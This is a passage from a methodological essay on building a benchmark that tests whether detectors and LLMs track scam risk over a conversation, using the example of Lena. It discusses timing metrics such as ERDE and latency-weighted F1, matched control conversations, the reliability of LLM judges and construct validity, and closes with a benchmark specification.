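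*Reworded turns* test whether the estimate stays the same when only the style changes. A detector that calls everything a scam would pass this test, so the benchmark also needs edits that should change the estimate.

The last control is *a turn that should lower the risk*. It identifies detectors whose risk estimates can only rise. In Lena's case, this turn is her call to the management company on a number from its own website. In an equally important third version, she calls a number that Harris gave her. The risk should then stay roughly where it was, because Harris could have arranged for someone to answer. A detector that has learned only to lower its estimate in response to the word "confirmed" will do so after both calls.

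### Scoring a warning by when it comes

A late warning may be useless to Lena, so accuracy alone isn't enough. Losada and Crestani proposed the early risk detection error (ERDE) in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use* (2016), and eRisk adopted it. The system reads a person's messages in order and may raise one final alarm. It then receives a cost:

- c<sub>fp</sub> for a false alarm
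- c<sub>fn</sub> for a missed case
- c<sub>tp</sub> × L<sub>o</sub>(k) for a correct alarm after k messages
- 0 for correctly staying silent

The delay penalty is

L<sub>o</sub>(k) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e<sup>k−o</sup>)

and ERDE<sub>o</sub> is the average cost per person, so lower is better. The number o sets the point at which the penalty reaches one half. With o = 5, a correct alarm costs 0.12 after three messages, 0.50 after five and 0.95 after eight. eRisk sets c<sub>fn</sub> and c<sub>tp</sub> to 1, so a very late alarm costs as much as none. It sets c<sub>fp</sub> to roughly the share of positive cases, since otherwise a system could do well by always staying silent when positives are rare.

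Sadeque and colleagues proposed *latency-weighted F1* in *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media* to address problems with ERDE. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, give the version that eRisk now reports alongside it:

penalty(k) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e<sup>−p(k−1)</sup>)

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × (1 − median penalty)

The median covers only correct alarms, and eRisk uses p = 0.0078. To see how the two measures behave, take 100 conversations, of which 10 are scams, and set c<sub>fp</sub> to 0.1:

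| Detector | ERDE<sub>5</sub> | ERDE<sub>50</sub> | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every scam at message 3, no false alarms | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.99 |
| Catches every scam at message 8, no false alarms | 0.095 | 0.000 | 0.97 |
| Raises an alarm at message 1 of every conversation | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.18 |
| Never raises an alarm | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

ERDE<sub>5</sub> rates a detector that warns everyone immediately slightly better than one that makes no mistakes but needs eight messages. The eRisk 2025 results show a similar problem. Several runs had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.11, about the share of depressed users in the data, so they had flagged nearly everybody. Their ERDE<sub>5</sub> was 0.11, the same as that of a run that found only 1% of the depressed users. The run with the highest F1 (0.85) scored 0.09. Both ERDE<sub>50</sub> and latency-weighted F1 separated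 this best run from the two kinds of failure (0.03 compared with 0.10 and 0.11 for ERDE<sub>50</sub>, and 0.82 compared with 0.20 and 0.02 for latency-weighted F1).

Trotzek and colleagues found a related problem in the 2017 competition, which released each user's posts in ten batches. Most depressed users had written so much that even an alarm after the first batch came too late for ERDE<sub>5</sub>. A system that flagged only the 18 depressed users who wrote the least, out of 52, would have scored 10.61%, almost the same as the 10.60% for perfect predictions. Trotzek and colleagues suggested measuring delay as a percentage of each user's posts instead. Parapar and colleagues object that a real system doesn't know how many posts are still to come. That seems a good reason not to judge a deployed system this way, even though the organisers know the total when they calculate the score.

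Latency-weighted F1 also has weaknesses. At eRisk's setting, the penalty reaches one half only at about message 142, so the score is almost the same whether Lena gets her warning before or after she pays. If researchers raise p so that the penalty reaches one half at message 4, the perfect but slow detector in the table drops to 0.14, below the constant alarm. On a benchmark with equal numbers of scams and honest conversations, a constant alarm gets 0.67 at any setting, because its F1 is 0.67 and it is never late. And because the penalty is based on the median, a detector that catches six scams at the first message and four after the payment gets no penalty for delay.

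Systems can also improve on a timing measure without detecting more cases. Chiu trained a small network to decide when to raise the alarm and used ERDE<sub>50</sub> to choose when to stop training. Compared with a fixed threshold, the network lowered ERDE<sub>50</sub> from 0.08 to 0.07 on the official test, and the median alarm came one round earlier, but F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.69.

Measuring alert time at a fixed false alarm rate prevents a detector from scoring well by constantly raising alarms, because a detector that gives every conversation the same score can meet the limit only by never raising one. But early false alarms can still lengthen the alert time, as in PreScam, and so can leaving missed scams out of the average. A detector that catches one scam in ten, five messages early, has an alert time of 5 messages if missed scams are left out, but 0.5 if they count as zero. A better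 rule would allow alarms, at any point, in at most, say, 5% of honest conversations, count missed scams as zero, and report the share of scams caught before the payment.

These measures all depend on alarms, so they should accompany a direct test of the estimates. One option is to calculate AUC only within matched pairs, comparing the two versions at the same message number after they diverge. A position-only baseline and a constant alarm both score exactly 50%.

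### Giving every system the same chance

A fair test has to give an LLM that hasn't been fine-tuned the information a trained encoder learns from its examples, such as how common scams are, how long the conversations last and where one label ends and the next begins. This information goes in the prompt. The next steps are adding worked examples and then fine-tuning the LLM on the encoder's training data. If the score rises sharply when the prompt explains the labels, the model mainly lacked information about the test. If only fine-tuning helps, the model may have learned something about scams, or only the habits of the people who wrote the scam conversations. To make the second explanation less likely, versions of the same scenario should not be split between the training and test data.

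Researchers should run each LLM with and without reasoning, since writing out the steps closed large gaps on simpler tasks such as listing words and following swaps. They should also choose every system's alarm threshold using separate data.

Human scores show whether a task is reasonable. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of their benchmarks, with each person judging items that someone else had edited. They scored almost the same on original and edited film reviews (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews weren't noticeably harder for people. On a test of which person or thing a phrase refers to, their F1 fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so a small part of the model's 15-point drop may reflect harder questions. For scams, the comparison group should include ordinary people as well as fraud investigators, and both should see the same prefixes and background information as the models.

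An LLM judge adds another source of error. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) measured how often models changed their answers when the same turns came in a different order. With exact matching on synthetic dialogues, 8.5% to 18.5% of answers changed. With LLM judges on other dialogues, 50% to 85% changed, depending on the judge and the model. The different dialogues may explain part of the gap, but a result that varies this much with the scoring method is hard to use. An LLM's agreement with people also depends on how fine the labels are. When Yuan and colleagues had an LLM label speech acts in 85 sentences, its kappa with human labels was 0.53 for 51 categories and 0.88 for five broad ones.

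The simplest remedy is to avoid judges. Xu and colleagues had models choose from a fixed list of actions and causes so that a program could score the answers. If a judge is unavoidable, researchers should check its answers against those of several people, using the exact labels it will use, and do this separately for each model it scores.

### Whether the score measures what its name says

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability or condition it claims to measure. Even a carefully scored test can have a misleading name. In Losada and Crestani's work on early detection of depression, "early" means after reading few posts, not soon after the illness begins. They identified depressed users by the users' own statements that they had been diagnosed, sometimes years before, and some users wrote most of their posts after the diagnosis. A detection based on few posts may therefore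 come late in the illness.

The test may also partly measure whether someone writes about depression. Chiu found nine users in the control group whom the system consistently classified as depressed, and describes them as writing empathetically about depression. Losada and Crestani had deliberately included such people, many of whom had a depressed relative, to make the original collection more realistic. Like an honest landlord who sets a deadline, these users show a cue associated with the risk when the risk itself is absent.

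For scams, the most important decision is how to define risk before the outcome is known. The label should be the danger that a careful reader would see in the conversation so far, given what Lena has confirmed and what she stands to lose. Her two stories contain the same six messages from Harris, so no reader could tell before her checks whether he is honest, and a label based on the ending would penalise a model for being rightly unsure. Experts will sometimes disagree about the exact message at which the danger changes, as psychologists did about self-harm, so the scoring should allow a small margin.

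### A specification

A benchmark also needs enough scenarios. In the housing study, GPT-4o's false alarm rate of 20% had a wide 95% interval, from 5% to 40%, because the 60 honest conversations came from only 20 scenarios. With 100 equally varied scenarios, the interval would shrink to roughly 12% to 28%.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Crossed set | 100 scenarios × 4 courses of events × 2 wordings = 800 conversations, with equal length within each scenario |
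| Courses of events | (a) a new account and no check; (b) a new account, then an independent check; (c) a new account, then a check through the contact's own number; (d) the messages of (b), with the new account after the check |
| Ordinary set | Real scams and honest conversations in a realistic ratio, including long ones |
| Labels | At least three experts rate the danger after each message without seeing the rest; a margin of one message |
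| Controls | Message number only; observable length and amount of text; latest message only; earlier messages shuffled |
| Systems | Encoders; LLMs with a bare prompt, with label definitions and base rates, with examples, and after fine-tuning; reasoning off and on; ordinary people and investigators |
| Main score | Share of matched pairs in which the riskier version gets the higher estimate at the same message, plus contrast consistency |
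| Timing | Share of scams caught before payment, and alert time with misses as zero, when 5% of honest conversations trigger an alarm |
| Uncertainty | Resample whole scenarios, since versions of one story aren't independent |

Only course (b) in the crossed set ends safely, so a model that always raises an alarm would be correct on 75% of the endings. But it would score 50% on the matched pairs and have a contrast consistency of zero.

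If LLMs recognise cues but can't track risk, their estimates should differ between the two wordings but hardly at all between the courses of events, even with definitions, examples and reasoning. If their estimates distinguish (b) from (a) but not from (d), they detect evidence but fail to track what it applies to. If a model fails with a bare prompt but succeeds with a clear definition, and people score about the same as the model, the failure was mostly due to how the question was asked.
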